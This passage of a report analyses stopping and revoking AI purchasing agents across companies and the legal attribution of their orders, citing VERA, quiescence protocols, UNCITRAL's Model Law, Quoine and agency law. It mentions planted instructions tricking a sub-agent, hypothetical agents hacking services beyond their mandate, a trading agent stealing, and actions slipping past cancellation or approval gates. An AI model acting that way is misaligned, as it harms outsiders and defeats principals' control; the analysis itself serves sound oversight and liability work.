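Cancelling everything below a withdrawn grant can stop work that is still authorised. Suppose the manufacturer's maintenance department has its own agent, which has also given the sub-agent permission to order parts, and the sub-agent has passed some of the work to a shipping agent at another company. If the manufacturer withdraws only the grant that came through the purchasing agent, the sub-agent and the shipping agent should be able to keep working for maintenance, but a system that cancels everything downstream would stop them both.

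The opposite error is also possible. Without a grant from maintenance, both agents should stop. But a system that checks only its own company's agents would miss the shipping agent, which could continue without valid permission.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose an exact rule. Imagine a diagram, *G*, in which each agent is a point and each grant is an arrow, starting from trusted principals. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a principal. Let reach(*G*) be the set of all such agents, and *e* the grant that someone withdraws. The agents that lose their authority are

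reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*),

which means those that had a path before the withdrawal and have none after it. The surviving grant must of course cover the action. If maintenance allowed orders of up to 5,000 euros, the sub-agent still could not order parts for 38,000.

A system must calculate the effects of simultaneous withdrawals together. If the manufacturer withdraws both grants and the system processes each withdrawal separately, it will count the other grant as still supporting the sub-agent each time, and will revoke nothing. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on almost 40,000 sets of withdrawals in random diagrams. On average, it missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

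They also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, 20 times each. In the 320 withdrawals where the affected agent had another valid grant, VERA's rule always kept it working, while cancelling everything downstream always stopped it. A rule confined to one company's agents missed some of the consequences in all 880 cases where they crossed a company boundary. The repeated runs were meant to be identical, so the evidence amounts to 25 artificial cases, which show that the errors occur but not how common they are in business.

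VERA lets a seller check the result from signed evidence without contacting a central service. For a diagram of 2,000 agents, the check took just under half a second, and the seller needs to repeat it only when new revocation data arrive. But the evidence was about two thirds the size of the full signed diagram, so a seller in Singapore might learn a lot about who works for whom. The rule also applies only where a single grant is enough. If the purchasing and maintenance departments must both approve, losing either approval should end the permission. VERA does not deliver the notices, so the delay remains.

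### Work that continues after the withdrawal

An agent's work can continue even after its software reports that it has stopped. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source agent toolkits and found that actions could still take effect after a run had been cancelled or timed out. In all five toolkits that can pause for approval before an action, a parallel action could go ahead while the run was waiting for a person's decision. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the toolkit that every action has to pass through, which works only if the agent cannot bypass it.

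Work spread over several companies is harder to stop. In an example adapted from Zhu and Wang, the purchasing agent puts a task in a queue at the second US company and reserves parts with the seller before 10:00. The manufacturer then cancels the job, receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's token and sees its program end. The sub-agent can still take the task from the queue and turn the reservation into an order if the seller doesn't check the permission again at that point.

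Cancellation is only a request in two widely used protocols, the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to one another. The receiving side tries to comply, but it may already have passed the work on, so a confirmation of cancellation is weak evidence that the work has stopped.

Zhu and Wang therefore define a stricter condition, quiescence. A withdrawn permission is quiescent when it can no longer cause a new effect and the records account for every relevant action that a service accepted before it began refusing the permission. Agents may continue to work under other permissions. The protocol for establishing quiescence has six steps, which would apply to the purchase as follows.

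1. The manufacturer's server permanently records the withdrawal, and nobody can issue or pass on permissions under the old grant any more. The server also fixes the list of services and connections that the check has to cover.
2. The parties identify the tasks, tokens, queued messages and reservations that depend on the withdrawn grant.
3. Each service installs a barrier, and from then on it rejects any action that relies on the grant.
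4. The companies match every task that one sent to another with a single outcome, namely that the recipient accepted it, rejected it or let it expire.
5. Each service signs a report of what it has stopped, what it accepted before its barrier and what it cannot determine.
6. A verifier combines the reports and issues a certificate if they are complete and consistent.

The matching in step 4 is necessary because two companies can both truthfully report that they have nothing outstanding while a message is still travelling between them. Work that has a second, independent grant may continue, but only after explicitly switching to that grant. VERA determines which agents keep their authority, whereas this step deals with the tasks they had already begun under the old authority.

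The verifier can reach three verdicts. "Quiescent" means all the conditions hold, "not quiescent" means there is evidence of live work, and "indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory. The verifier never counts a service's silence as success, however long it lasts.

If the seller installed its barrier at 10:10, when its old data ran out, the 10:04 order would fall before the barrier, and the seller would issue a signed receipt for it. The certificate would then confirm that no further order could follow and that the records account for this one. It would not cancel the order, because quiescence, as Zhu and Wang state explicitly, is not a rollback.

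Tests of the protocol covered 17 small cases on a local system, using harmless records in place of real purchases. In the main comparison, a program had already scheduled an action when the controller intervened.

| Intervention | Cases | Was the late action accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Yes, both times |
| Withdrawal recorded, but no barrier at the service | 1 | Yes |
| Withdrawal recorded and barrier installed | 2 | No |
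| The same, after a restart or with a program using outdated data | 2 | No |

The outcome depended on the barrier at the receiving service, which is consistent with the OpenClaw case, where the user could not stop the agent by sending it messages. All 17 cases ended as expected. A separately written checking program confirmed every result and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had falsified to test it. But no outside service took part, so the tests do not show how long three companies on three continents would need to obtain a certificate.

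Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol never wrongly certifies quiescence if nine assumptions hold. Two more are needed to guarantee that a certificate eventually arrives. The most demanding assumption is that the list from step 1 covers every route by which the old grant could cause an effect, because a forgotten queue could make the certificate false. The services must also enforce their barriers and report accurately. If a service offers no way to install a barrier or inspect its outstanding work, the result stays indeterminate, as it probably would with an ordinary web shop today. Even an indeterminate result would be useful to the manufacturer if it identified the company that had not yet confirmed.

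### Who may revoke, and how to prevent abuse

Several parties have good reasons to stop an agent, but they should not all have the same power to do so. It is sensible to base each party's power on what it granted or controls.

| Party | What it should be able to withdraw | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Its whole grant and everything that depends on it | The manufacturer no longer needs the parts |
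| Operator | The agents it runs and the grants they passed on | One of the three sub-agents keeps repeating orders |
| Platform | All agents that use a certain product or version | The provider finds a security flaw in its software |
| Issuer | The credentials it issued | A thief has copied the manufacturer's key |

The principal's right to withdraw an agent's authority is of little use if someone else controls the only means of doing so. *Managed TLS Under Migration* describes this problem on the web, where website owners generally can't directly revoke certificates that a hosting platform manages for them, because the platform holds the private key. A manufacturer whose US provider manages all its agents' tokens could be in the same position, perhaps during a dispute with that provider. A standard should therefore let the principal request revocation from the issuer without going through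 the operator.

The power to revoke can also be abused. During a shortage of parts, a competitor could forge a withdrawal and shut the manufacturer out of the market for a day. VERA accepts a withdrawal only if the organisation that made the grant has signed it, and in its tests the software rejected all 500 attempts by others. It also links the entries in its revocation log, so a seller that has seen a withdrawal would notice if someone later removed it. Someone can still delay the notice by intercepting it before it reaches the seller, which is another reason to refuse requests when the data are too old.

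A signature check doesn't help if the thief has the manufacturer's own key. But a false withdrawal usually does less harm than a false grant. It stops purchases until the manufacturer notices, while a false grant lets the thief spend the manufacturer's money. So it makes sense to let any one of several officers end a permission but require two to restore it. The issuer could also report every withdrawal to the manufacturer through a separate channel, such as a phone call.

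In doubtful cases, a temporary suspension would be better than a final withdrawal. The first draft of the token status list, Looker's *OAuth Status List* (2023), allowed for a range of statuses. If the second US company suspected a fault in a sub-agent, it could suspend that sub-agent's token within minutes and ask the manufacturer to confirm that it wanted parts costing 38,000 euros.

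## Whose act it is in law

If the manufacturer had never withdrawn its permission, the sub-agent would have been authorised to place the order at 10:04, but a court might still have to decide whose order it was. Software cannot own money or appear as a defendant, and nobody at the manufacturer knew of this order when the sub-agent placed it. A contract normally requires each party to express its will to be bound, so a manufacturer that regretted the purchase could argue that it never expressed that will.

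The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts treaties and model laws on commerce, addressed this argument in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. The Model Law covers computer systems that can act without human review, including those that may respond differently to the same input, as language models do. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in the accompanying guide that the drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because these could suggest that software has a will of its own. They regarded software as a tool, so whatever it does has to be attributed to a person.

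No state appears to have enacted the Model Law. UNCITRAL (2026) lists no enactments in its September overview, but the overview has no column for this text and could have omitted one. Commonwealth countries may be among the first to enact it. In September 2025 the Commonwealth adopted its own model law to help members implement this and other recent UNCITRAL texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

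### Contracts that nobody reviewed

Under article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed what the software did. The manufacturer's argument would therefore fail, but it could still raise other objections. If the manufacturer and the seller had agreed that a manager must approve every large order, a large order without approval could still be invalid because it would break their agreement. If the manufacturer had kept the approval rule to itself, the question would be whether the agent had authority, which is a matter of agency law.

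Under Article 10, a party that breaks a legal rule cannot escape the consequences solely because it used an automated system. If the manufacturer's payment software fails to process the seller's invoice, the manufacturer is in breach of contract just as if a clerk had overlooked it. The same applies to duties under data protection or consumer law. The drafters first considered requiring the operator to ensure that the system complied with the law, but they addressed the rule to the contracting parties instead because the operator may be a third party. Article 10 creates no new duties, so the seller must rely on a breach of some other rule.

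Air Canada tried a similar defence in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot told him that customers could buy a ticket at full price and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after the journey. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and ordered it to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

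The decision supports the idea behind article 10, but other courts do not have to follow it. It also concerned misleading information on a company's own website, and nobody disputed whose chatbot it was. That question is harder to settle when several companies run parts of the system.

### Which company "uses" the sub-agent

Under Article 7, if the parties to the contract have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies. For example, the manufacturer and the seller could agree that any order with a chain of signatures leading back to the manufacturer's key counts as the manufacturer's order. Without such an agreement, the article attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

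The second rule would be easy to apply if the manufacturer ran its own purchasing agent, but in the purchase from Singapore, three companies could each be described as using the sub-agent. UNCITRAL's guide tells courts to look for the person with the strongest link to the action and lists factors that may be relevant.

| Factor | German manufacturer | First US company | Second US company |
|---|---|---|---|
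| Who deployed the system | Set the purchasing agent to work | Passed the task to the sub-agents | Put the sub-agents into operation |
| Who controlled it | Set the budget and the end date | Set the sub-agent's limit | Configured the sub-agent |
| Who benefits | Receives the parts | Earns a fee | Earns a fee |
| What the contract is for | Needs the parts for production | Has no use for them | Has no use for them |

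Established practice between the parties is also a factor, but it doesn't help if they have never traded before. Deployment and control point partly to the US companies, while benefit and purpose point clearly to the manufacturer. An ordinary order seems best attributed to the manufacturer. The manufacturer might object that it had never heard of the sub-agents, but the guide does not require a user to know about each operation that follows from its instructions.

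However, the guide doesn't rank the factors, and a court could instead find that the first US company used the sub-agents to provide its service. UNCITRAL accepts that the user may be acting on behalf of someone else, and leaves that relationship to agency law. On this reading, the manufacturer would owe the price only if the first US company had actual or apparent authority to buy on the manufacturer's behalf. Without that authority, the seller's customer might be the first US company itself.

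Courts in two countries could apply the same words to the same order and attribute it to different companies. An agreed procedure avoids this, and parties who have never dealt with each other can adopt one by joining a trading platform whose rules include it. But the procedure binds only those who accept it, so the seller could not use it to make the second US company pay.

Article 7 also assumes that the seller can prove where the order came from. If a thief had copied the sub-agent's key and ordered the parts, other law would determine whether the manufacturer or the seller bore the loss. UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce has rules on this.

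### An order at ten times the market price

Now suppose the sub-agent pays 38,000 euros for parts with a market price of 3,800 euros. The order is still below the sub-agent's limit of 40,000 euros, the signatures are valid, and the order passes the seller's checks.

The order remains the manufacturer's act, because article 7 does not allow anyone to deny attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. Relief could come from article 8, which states may include or leave out. It prevents the seller from relying on the order if two conditions are met:

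1. The manufacturer could not reasonably have expected the order.
2. The seller knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the manufacturer did not expect it.

The first condition is probably met, although one could object that a buyer who uses an AI agent should expect strange orders, since everybody knows agents make mistakes. According to the guide, the court considers the particular action in its circumstances, and a buyer can know that agents sometimes fail without expecting to pay ten times the price.

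The second condition depends more on the market. A seller that normally charges 3,800 euros for these parts should suspect an error. But during a shortage, a manufacturer whose production line has stopped may pay ten times the usual price, so the seller would have less reason to ask questions.

Article 8 also covers interference by third parties, so it could apply to the hidden instructions that trick a sub-agent into ordering an expensive substitute. If a stranger planted them and the price was normal for that part, an honest seller would have no reason to suspect anything and could enforce the order, but a seller that planted the instructions itself could not enforce it.

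If both conditions are met, the seller cannot use the order to claim that a contract exists or that it includes the inflated price. Article 8 has no rule for returning parts that the seller has already shipped, so national law would have to govern their return.

The drafters made the article optional because many legal systems already have rules on mistakes, and a special rule might interfere with them. The article also treats similar errors differently depending on whether a person or an agent makes them. If a clerk had mistakenly agreed to pay 38,000 euros, the manufacturer could rely only on the ordinary law of mistake, but if an agent had done so, it could also rely on article 8. UNCITRAL acknowledges that this departs from its usual policy of applying the same law to contracts however people make them. The difference may be justified because a buyer has less control over an agent than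 over a clerk, but the buyer also chose to use the agent.

### Earlier laws on automated contracts

The Model Law builds on Article 12 of the UN Electronic Communications Convention of 2005, under which a contract between two automated systems, or between a system and a person, is not invalid merely because nobody reviewed it. When UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law, the Convention was in force in 18 states, and more than 30 had enacted its main provisions. Singapore has joined the Convention, but Germany and the United States have not. The Convention could still apply to the purchase if Singapore law governed the contract, because it requires the buyer and seller to be in different countries but does not require both countries to have joined.

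Nearly every US state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute. Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN) in 2000. Both use the term "electronic agent" for software that acts without a person reviewing each step.

| Text | Is a contract valid without human review? | Whose act is it? | What if the software does something unexpected? |
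|---|---|---|---|
| UETA | Yes | The person's, if it was "the act of the person", which includes acts through software | Mostly left to the law of mistake |
| E-SIGN | Yes, if the software's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound | Left to other law | No rule |
| Convention of 2005 | Yes | No rule | No rule |
| Model Law of 2024 | Yes | Decided by an agreed procedure, or else the user's | Optional article 8 |

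Automated contracts can be valid under all these texts, but the older texts give little guidance on chains of operators. E-SIGN makes validity depend on attribution but doesn't explain how to establish it. UETA's official commentary treats an electronic agent as a person's tool, which works well when it is clear whose tool it is. UNCITRAL's earlier texts assume that the parties operate the software themselves or have someone operate it for them. Kern's *From Code to Consent* considers those texts inadequate for AI that acts autonomously.

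Under UETA and the Convention, someone who mistypes an order on a website that offers no chance to correct it can, under certain conditions, withdraw it. Neither text gives this right to a buyer whose own software made the error.

### Whose knowledge counted in Quoine

If the seller's software accepts the overpriced order at night, it is unclear what the seller "knew". The Model Law has no rule for determining the state of mind of someone who acts through software. Its drafters considered one but left the matter to judges. The best-known judgment is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

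Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, and offers on its exchange dwindled. Its platform then calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed money might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best available price. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose software used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when the market was nearly empty. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin, so the customers paid roughly 250 times the going price. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

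Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 should not profit from it. Under Singapore law, this defence depends on what the other side knew about the mistake. The programs had traded without anyone watching, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reported that four of the five judges formed the majority. They held that the programmer's knowledge counted, from the time of programming until the programs made the contract. They also held that a person running the program could not ignore a mistake they learned of during that time.

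The programmer was Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2. The majority asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he set it to exploit such mistakes. It found that he set the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The morning after the trades, he sent Quoine an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown", but what he knew by then was irrelevant because the contracts already existed. The majority also found that the customers were mistaken about how the platform would work, not about the terms of the trades. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

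The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, preferred to ask what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. His test would probably favour the manufacturer in the case of the parts, because no sensible trader would think an offer at ten times the usual price was genuine unless there was a shortage. The majority's test would favour the seller unless the seller's programmer had foreseen such orders and set out to profit from them.

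The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always respond the same way to the same input. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, leaves open whether the reasoning extends to AI agents. An agent may do something its programmer never considered, so the programmer's intentions may reveal little. But if the law considers only those intentions, the people who control an agent could disown any unexpected action it takes. Mance's test avoids this problem but makes contracts less certain, because parties cannot know in advance what a court will consider reasonable.

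The majority's test may still work if only the buyer uses an AI agent. The test depends on what the party that was not mistaken knew, and if the seller uses conventional ordering software, a court can examine the programmer's intentions. The test is harder to apply when the seller uses an AI agent too. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning does not reliably show how it reached its result, so a court could be misled if it relied on a remark in the seller's agent's reasoning that the buyer had obviously made an error.

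Article 8 would be easier for a mistaken buyer to use than the majority's test, because it is enough that the seller should have known of the error, and the buyer need not prove that anyone meant to exploit it. But it might not have changed the result in *Quoine*, because it applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, and the exchange's terms described completed orders as irreversible.

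### Draft contract terms for businesses

Companies can agree on terms for automated contracting without waiting for legislation. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer terms that companies can put into a contract covering their future dealings or that a platform can include in its rules. They are drafting the terms for a joint project of UNCITRAL and the European Law Institute (ELI), an association that proposes improvements to European law. The May 2026 version is a working draft that ELI has not approved.

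Like article 7, the basic term makes the party using the system bear the legal effects of its actions. The parties then choose how to deal with an "unexpected outcome", for which the draft offers three alternative definitions. The definition they choose could decide who pays for the overpriced parts.

| An outcome is unexpected if it | Would the tenfold price qualify? |
|---|---|
| Falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | Only if the contract limits prices or requires orders at market price |
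| Is not one that the parties could reasonably expect | Probably |
| Deviates from the parameters or objectives that the user set | Not if the user set only a spending limit of 40,000 euros |

The draft also has four options for what follows.

- Option A frees the user from any unexpected outcome.
- Option B lets the user object promptly, after which both parties review the action and may agree to release the user.
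- Option C requires prompt notice from a user who does not want to be bound, but also lets the user keep the deal.
- Option D likewise requires prompt notice, and a user who fails to give it remains bound.

Options A, C and D are harder on sellers than article 8, because the manufacturer can escape the order even if the seller had no reason to suspect an error. Under option B, the seller can in effect refuse. Option C could also let a buyer wait briefly to see if prices rise before deciding whether to keep an order. Option D with a price limit written into the contract would be a sensible combination for strangers. The seller could check each order against the limit before accepting it, and would soon learn of any objection.

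The parties can also list which systems each of them may use. If the list includes the purchasing agent but not the three sub-agents, the draft offers three ways to treat an order from a sub-agent. The contract may not cover the order, using the sub-agent may be a breach of contract, or the user may have to accept the order and compensate the other party for any loss. Under the third option, the parties can also agree that the user may not call the outcome unexpected. That would suit the seller best and would encourage the manufacturer to find out which companies its provider hires.

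Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner note that their attribution term works only between the parties. It cannot help someone who never agreed to deal with the agent.

### Harm to outsiders

Suppose the sub-agent, while comparing prices, breaks into the website of another supplier in Singapore and takes it offline for a day. This supplier has no contract with the manufacturer or either US company. The Model Law would help the parts seller show whose order it received, but the other supplier could not use it to work out whom to sue.

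This is a serious criticism of the Model Law, because an agent that can browse, write code and send messages can harm many people who have no contract with its principal. A state could enact every article and still have no rule on who must compensate them.

Article 7 of the Model Law expressly leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other law. UNCITRAL describes attribution as identifying the person behind an action, which is normally a first step before other law determines liability. The Model Law also does not affect users' claims against the companies that provide their systems. These limits are reasonable, since a text on contracts could hardly settle the law of accidents for every country, and states might have been less willing to accept one that covered it. But they leave the supplier dependent on national rules that differ between countries.

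IMDA's paper examines how far such rules reach in Singapore. It summarises discussions among more than twenty lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives between March and May 2026, and makes no policy recommendations. Most participants thought that contract law and negligence could deal with many cases. Contracts are a good way to divide risks in advance, but people outside a contract generally cannot enforce it, so their main route is a negligence claim. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a foreseeable type of loss.

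The group tested these requirements on an invented case. Alice tells her AI assistant to register her for a popular class that opens at midnight, and to ask her before taking any high-impact action. The assistant needs her details, but the cloud service that stores them is down for maintenance. It hacks into the service rather than wait for Alice, who is asleep. The attack causes further downtime and exposes other customers' data, which criminals use for identity theft.

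All the requirements are hard to meet here. A duty towards everyone whom an assistant might harm comes close to a duty towards the whole world. The model's developer, the assistant's provider and Alice may each have taken reasonable precautions. It is hard to separate the effects of the model's training, the provider's design and Alice's instructions, and the victims may be unable to get the evidence. Hacking is also an unexpected result of asking for help with a class.

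### Losses that nobody could foresee

A defendant can be liable in negligence if it could have foreseen the type of harm, even if it could not have foreseen exactly how the harm would come about. IMDA gives the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company may not have foreseen the theft, but it could foresee that a trading agent might cause financial losses. The test does not always give a clear answer, because a court could describe the type of harm broadly, as financial loss, or narrowly, as loss through theft.

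As agents take on more kinds of work, they may cause types of harm that nobody could foresee. The group discussed several ways to deal with such losses.

| Option | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | The victim bears the loss | The victim had little control over the agent |
| Broader foreseeability | Anyone who uses or supplies agents accepts that they act unpredictably | Liability has no clear limit unless the law defines the types of harm |
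| Strict liability | Certain companies pay without proof of fault | Firms may avoid useful applications, and careful firms pay like careless ones |
| Limited strict liability | The same, but only for high-risk uses or consumer cases, up to a maximum amount, or for harm close to the defendant in the chain | Lawmakers must decide where to draw the limits |
| Presumptions | The defendant has to disprove a point that the victim would normally have to prove | A defendant who took every precaution may still escape |
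| Insurance | Insurers pay and spread the cost | The group left the details for later study |

Some members favoured strict liability because it would spare victims a technical dispute about who was at fault, and they expected clear liability to encourage better safeguards. Others replied that the law has traditionally reserved strict liability for inherently dangerous activities, and doubted that using an ordinary assistant is one. They also feared that users would become careless if somebody else always paid. A counterargument was that companies know the agents they release are unpredictable, so taking precautions should not excuse them from paying.

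The EU has gone further for defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive imposes liability without fault for harm from defects in AI systems that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It compensates only individuals, so it would not help the supplier whose website the sub-agent damaged. Under similar rules elsewhere, that supplier would also have to identify a defect, and an agent can behave unexpectedly without having one.

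One version of strict liability would suit cross-border cases particularly well. The law could name one company to compensate the victim first, and that company could then recover shares from the others. The group expected that choosing the company would be difficult and working out the shares would be slow. But the supplier in Singapore would need only one lawsuit, and the manufacturer and the two US companies would have to settle their shares among themselves.

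## When an agent's act binds its principal, before and after withdrawal

In a dispute over the 10:04 order, the German manufacturer's best defence is that it had withdrawn its permission four minutes earlier. Courts have long dealt with this defence, because employees and sales representatives sometimes keep making deals after their employer dismisses them.

### A human buyer's authority

Suppose the manufacturer employs a human buyer and tells her to order up to 50,000 euros' worth of parts. She has actual authority to place such orders, so they bind the manufacturer. US courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private association of lawyers. Under section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency Law* quotes, actual authority extends to acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands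 them. So the buyer could probably arrange delivery of the parts, but not rent a warehouse to stockpile them.

Apparent authority protects suppliers, who can't see the buyer's instructions. Suppose the manufacturer appoints the buyer head of purchasing and tells suppliers to deal with her, but privately limits her to 20,000 euros per order. A supplier that doesn't know about the limit can enforce an order for 38,000 euros. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual and apparent authority both require a reasonable belief based on something the principal said or did. The representative must hold that belief for actual authority, and the other party must hold it for apparent authority. The buyer therefore cannot create apparent authority just by exaggerating her own powers.

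Barnes (2021) dates the doctrine to the nineteenth century and quotes Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1891 that when a principal employs an agent, "the public understand him to have given the agent certain powers". Without the doctrine, a careful supplier would have to call the manufacturer before every sale, so employing a representative would save little time.

### Software in the representative's place

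The law of representation assumes that the representative is a legal person, which an AI agent is not. *Authority of Agents* (Bonell, 2003), a draft of international contract rules, covers the authority of "a person, the agent". The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

The two US companies, however, are legal persons, so depending on their contracts, the first could be the manufacturer's representative and the second a sub-representative. A firm that only rents out purchasing software may have no power to represent its customers. The order is then more likely to be the manufacturer's own act through a tool, as it could be under article 7 of the Model Law.

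Actual authority is hard to apply to software because it depends on what the representative reasonably understood. A court could ask what a sensible employee would have understood the same instructions to mean, or it could look only at the signed limits. Apparent authority is easier to apply because it depends on the principal's conduct and the seller's belief. If the manufacturer signs a statement that the holder of a certain key may order parts, that is conduct a seller can rely on. A sub-agent's own assurance that it has permission is not enough, however convincing.

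A court that regards the agent as only a tool may not need apparent authority, because it can ask how a reasonable seller would have understood the order. This will often lead to the same result as apparent authority would. But the detailed rules on withdrawal belong to the law of representation, so the court would have to apply them by analogy.

### What the law says about an unknown withdrawal

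UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organisation that works to harmonise private law, publishes the Principles of International Commercial Contracts. The Principles are not a treaty and usually apply only if the parties or an arbitrator choose them. The 2004 edition was the first with rules on representatives (UNIDROIT, 2004). Under article 2.2.10 of the current edition (UNIDROIT, 2016), the end of a representative's authority does not affect the other party unless that party "knew or ought to have known of it".

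*Authority of Agents* (Bonell, 1998) explains that UNIDROIT's drafters started from the 1983 Geneva Convention on Agency in the International Sale of Goods. The Convention has a nearly identical rule, but it needs ten member states to enter into force and has never had enough.

| Text | When withdrawal affects the other party | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UNIDROIT Principles, article 2.2.10 | When it knew or ought to have known | Applies mainly by agreement |
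| Restatement (Third) of Agency, section 3.11 | When it can no longer reasonably believe that the authority continues | Not a statute, but influential in US courts |
| German Civil Code, sections 170 to 173 | When the principal withdraws the authority in the required way, or when the other party knew or was negligent in not knowing | Binding law in Germany |
| Geneva Convention, article 19 | When it knew or ought to have known of the withdrawal or its cause | Not in force |

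Under the German rules, when the authority ends depends on how the seller learned of it. If the manufacturer told the seller directly, the authority lasts until the manufacturer tells the seller that it has ended. If the manufacturer announced the authority publicly, it must withdraw it in the same way. If the manufacturer gave its representative a signed document and the representative showed it to the seller, the authority lasts until the manufacturer gets the document back or has it declared void.

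A signed credential resembles such a document, but returning a digital file doesn't guarantee that no copies remain. German courts have also required the original, which can't be told apart from its copies when the document is a digital file. If a credential contains the address of a revocation list, it would make more sense to treat the credential as an announcement, which the manufacturer can withdraw through that list.

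### The legal answer for the 10:04 order

Under all four texts, the manufacturer would probably have to pay for the parts. It had signed a permission, the order was within the sub-agent's limit, and the seller had checked for withdrawals nine minutes earlier. The main doubt is whether the seller should have checked again before accepting an order for 38,000 euros.

This assumes that the seller accepted the order at 10:04. Under the UN sales convention, which Germany, Singapore and the United States have joined, a buyer can generally revoke an order if the revocation reaches the seller before the seller sends its acceptance. If the seller's automatic reply at 10:04 only confirmed receipt, and the seller planned to accept by shipping the parts, the manufacturer could still revoke the order at 10:20. The manufacturer should tell the seller explicitly that it is revoking the order, because a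 changed code on a revocation list doesn't identify any particular order.

Under US law, a principal ends a representative's actual authority by telling the representative that it is revoked, according to Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*. If the first US company is the manufacturer's representative and the manufacturer only cancels a token on a server, the company may keep its legal authority until it has notice. The same excerpts show that when an individual principal dies, the representative's authority ends only once the representative has notice of the death. A shopping assistant could keep ordering groceries for a dead subscriber, and it is unclear whether notice would have to reach the software or the firm that runs it.

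The technical and legal answers can therefore differ in both directions.

| Order | Does it pass a proper technical check? | Is the manufacturer bound? |
|---|---|---|
| The sub-agent orders parts at 09:52, within its limit | Yes | Yes |
| An agent orders parts after a trainee without power to buy has connected it | Yes | No, unless the company's own conduct suggested that the trainee had this power |
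| The sub-agent orders parts at 10:04 | Yes, with data nine minutes old | Probably |
| The sub-agent orders parts at 10:12, and the seller accepts without fetching new data | No | Probably not |
| An agent with an expired token orders parts under a director's valid mandate, and the seller accepts anyway | No | Yes |

If the manufacturer is not bound, a seller that dealt with a human representative could usually claim compensation from that person for acting without authority. If an AI agent placed the order, the seller would have to argue that one of the US companies was the representative.

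The second paragraph of article 2.2.10 lets a representative whose authority has been withdrawn do whatever is necessary to prevent harm to the principal. Suppose the parts are already at a German port and will incur storage charges unless someone files a customs form. The first US company, if it is the representative, would still have legal authority to file the form, but its agent would no longer have a valid token. A standard could let a narrow emergency permission survive withdrawal, though an attacker who had taken over the agent might try to abuse it.

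### When a published list counts as notice

Whether the seller "ought to have known" depends partly on when the withdrawal became visible. If the issuer didn't publish it until 10:05, checking the list at 10:04 could not have revealed it. If the issuer published it at 10:01, a fresh download at 10:04 would have revealed it, and the manufacturer could argue that it was reasonable to expect the seller to spend a few seconds checking such a large order. The seller could reply that a 15-minute limit is ordinary practice. That reply would be much stronger if the manufacturer had accepted the limit in advance.

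UNIDROIT's official commentary uses two examples to show when notice that an agent's authority has ended is sufficient. In one, a company announces a branch manager's appointment in a local newspaper and later announces the end of his authority in the same paper, which is sufficient notice to the branch's customers. In the other, a sales representative who has repeatedly dealt with a customer loses his authority because of insolvency proceedings. The legally required publicity for those proceedings is not sufficient notice to that customer.

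A revocation list whose address is in the manufacturer's own credential is more like the newspaper, because the seller knows where to look. A seller that never downloads it should bear the loss. A list on a website that the seller has no reason to visit is more like the insolvency notice.

When a German company removes a managing director or a holder of a general commercial power, it enters the removal in the commercial register. Under German commercial law, others must generally accept the entry as effective once it is published, unless they acted within 15 days of publication and can prove that they neither knew nor should have known of the removal. Legislators could take the same approach to withdrawing AI agents' permissions, with a limit in minutes instead of days.

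A standard could define when notice takes effect, so that both sides can work it out in advance. One possible rule is that a withdrawal takes effect against a seller when the seller learns of it or when the staleness bound on its last valid data runs out, whichever comes first. The seller in Singapore could then rely on its data until 10:10, and the manufacturer would know it was responsible for orders accepted before then. If the manufacturer wanted a shorter period, it could ask for one before granting the permission, though some sellers might refuse or charge more.

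It seems fair for the principal to bear the loss during this period, since it chose the agent and decided when to withdraw permission. The argument is weaker if a thief took over the agent, because neither side chose that. But the manufacturer can usually do more than the seller to protect its own keys.

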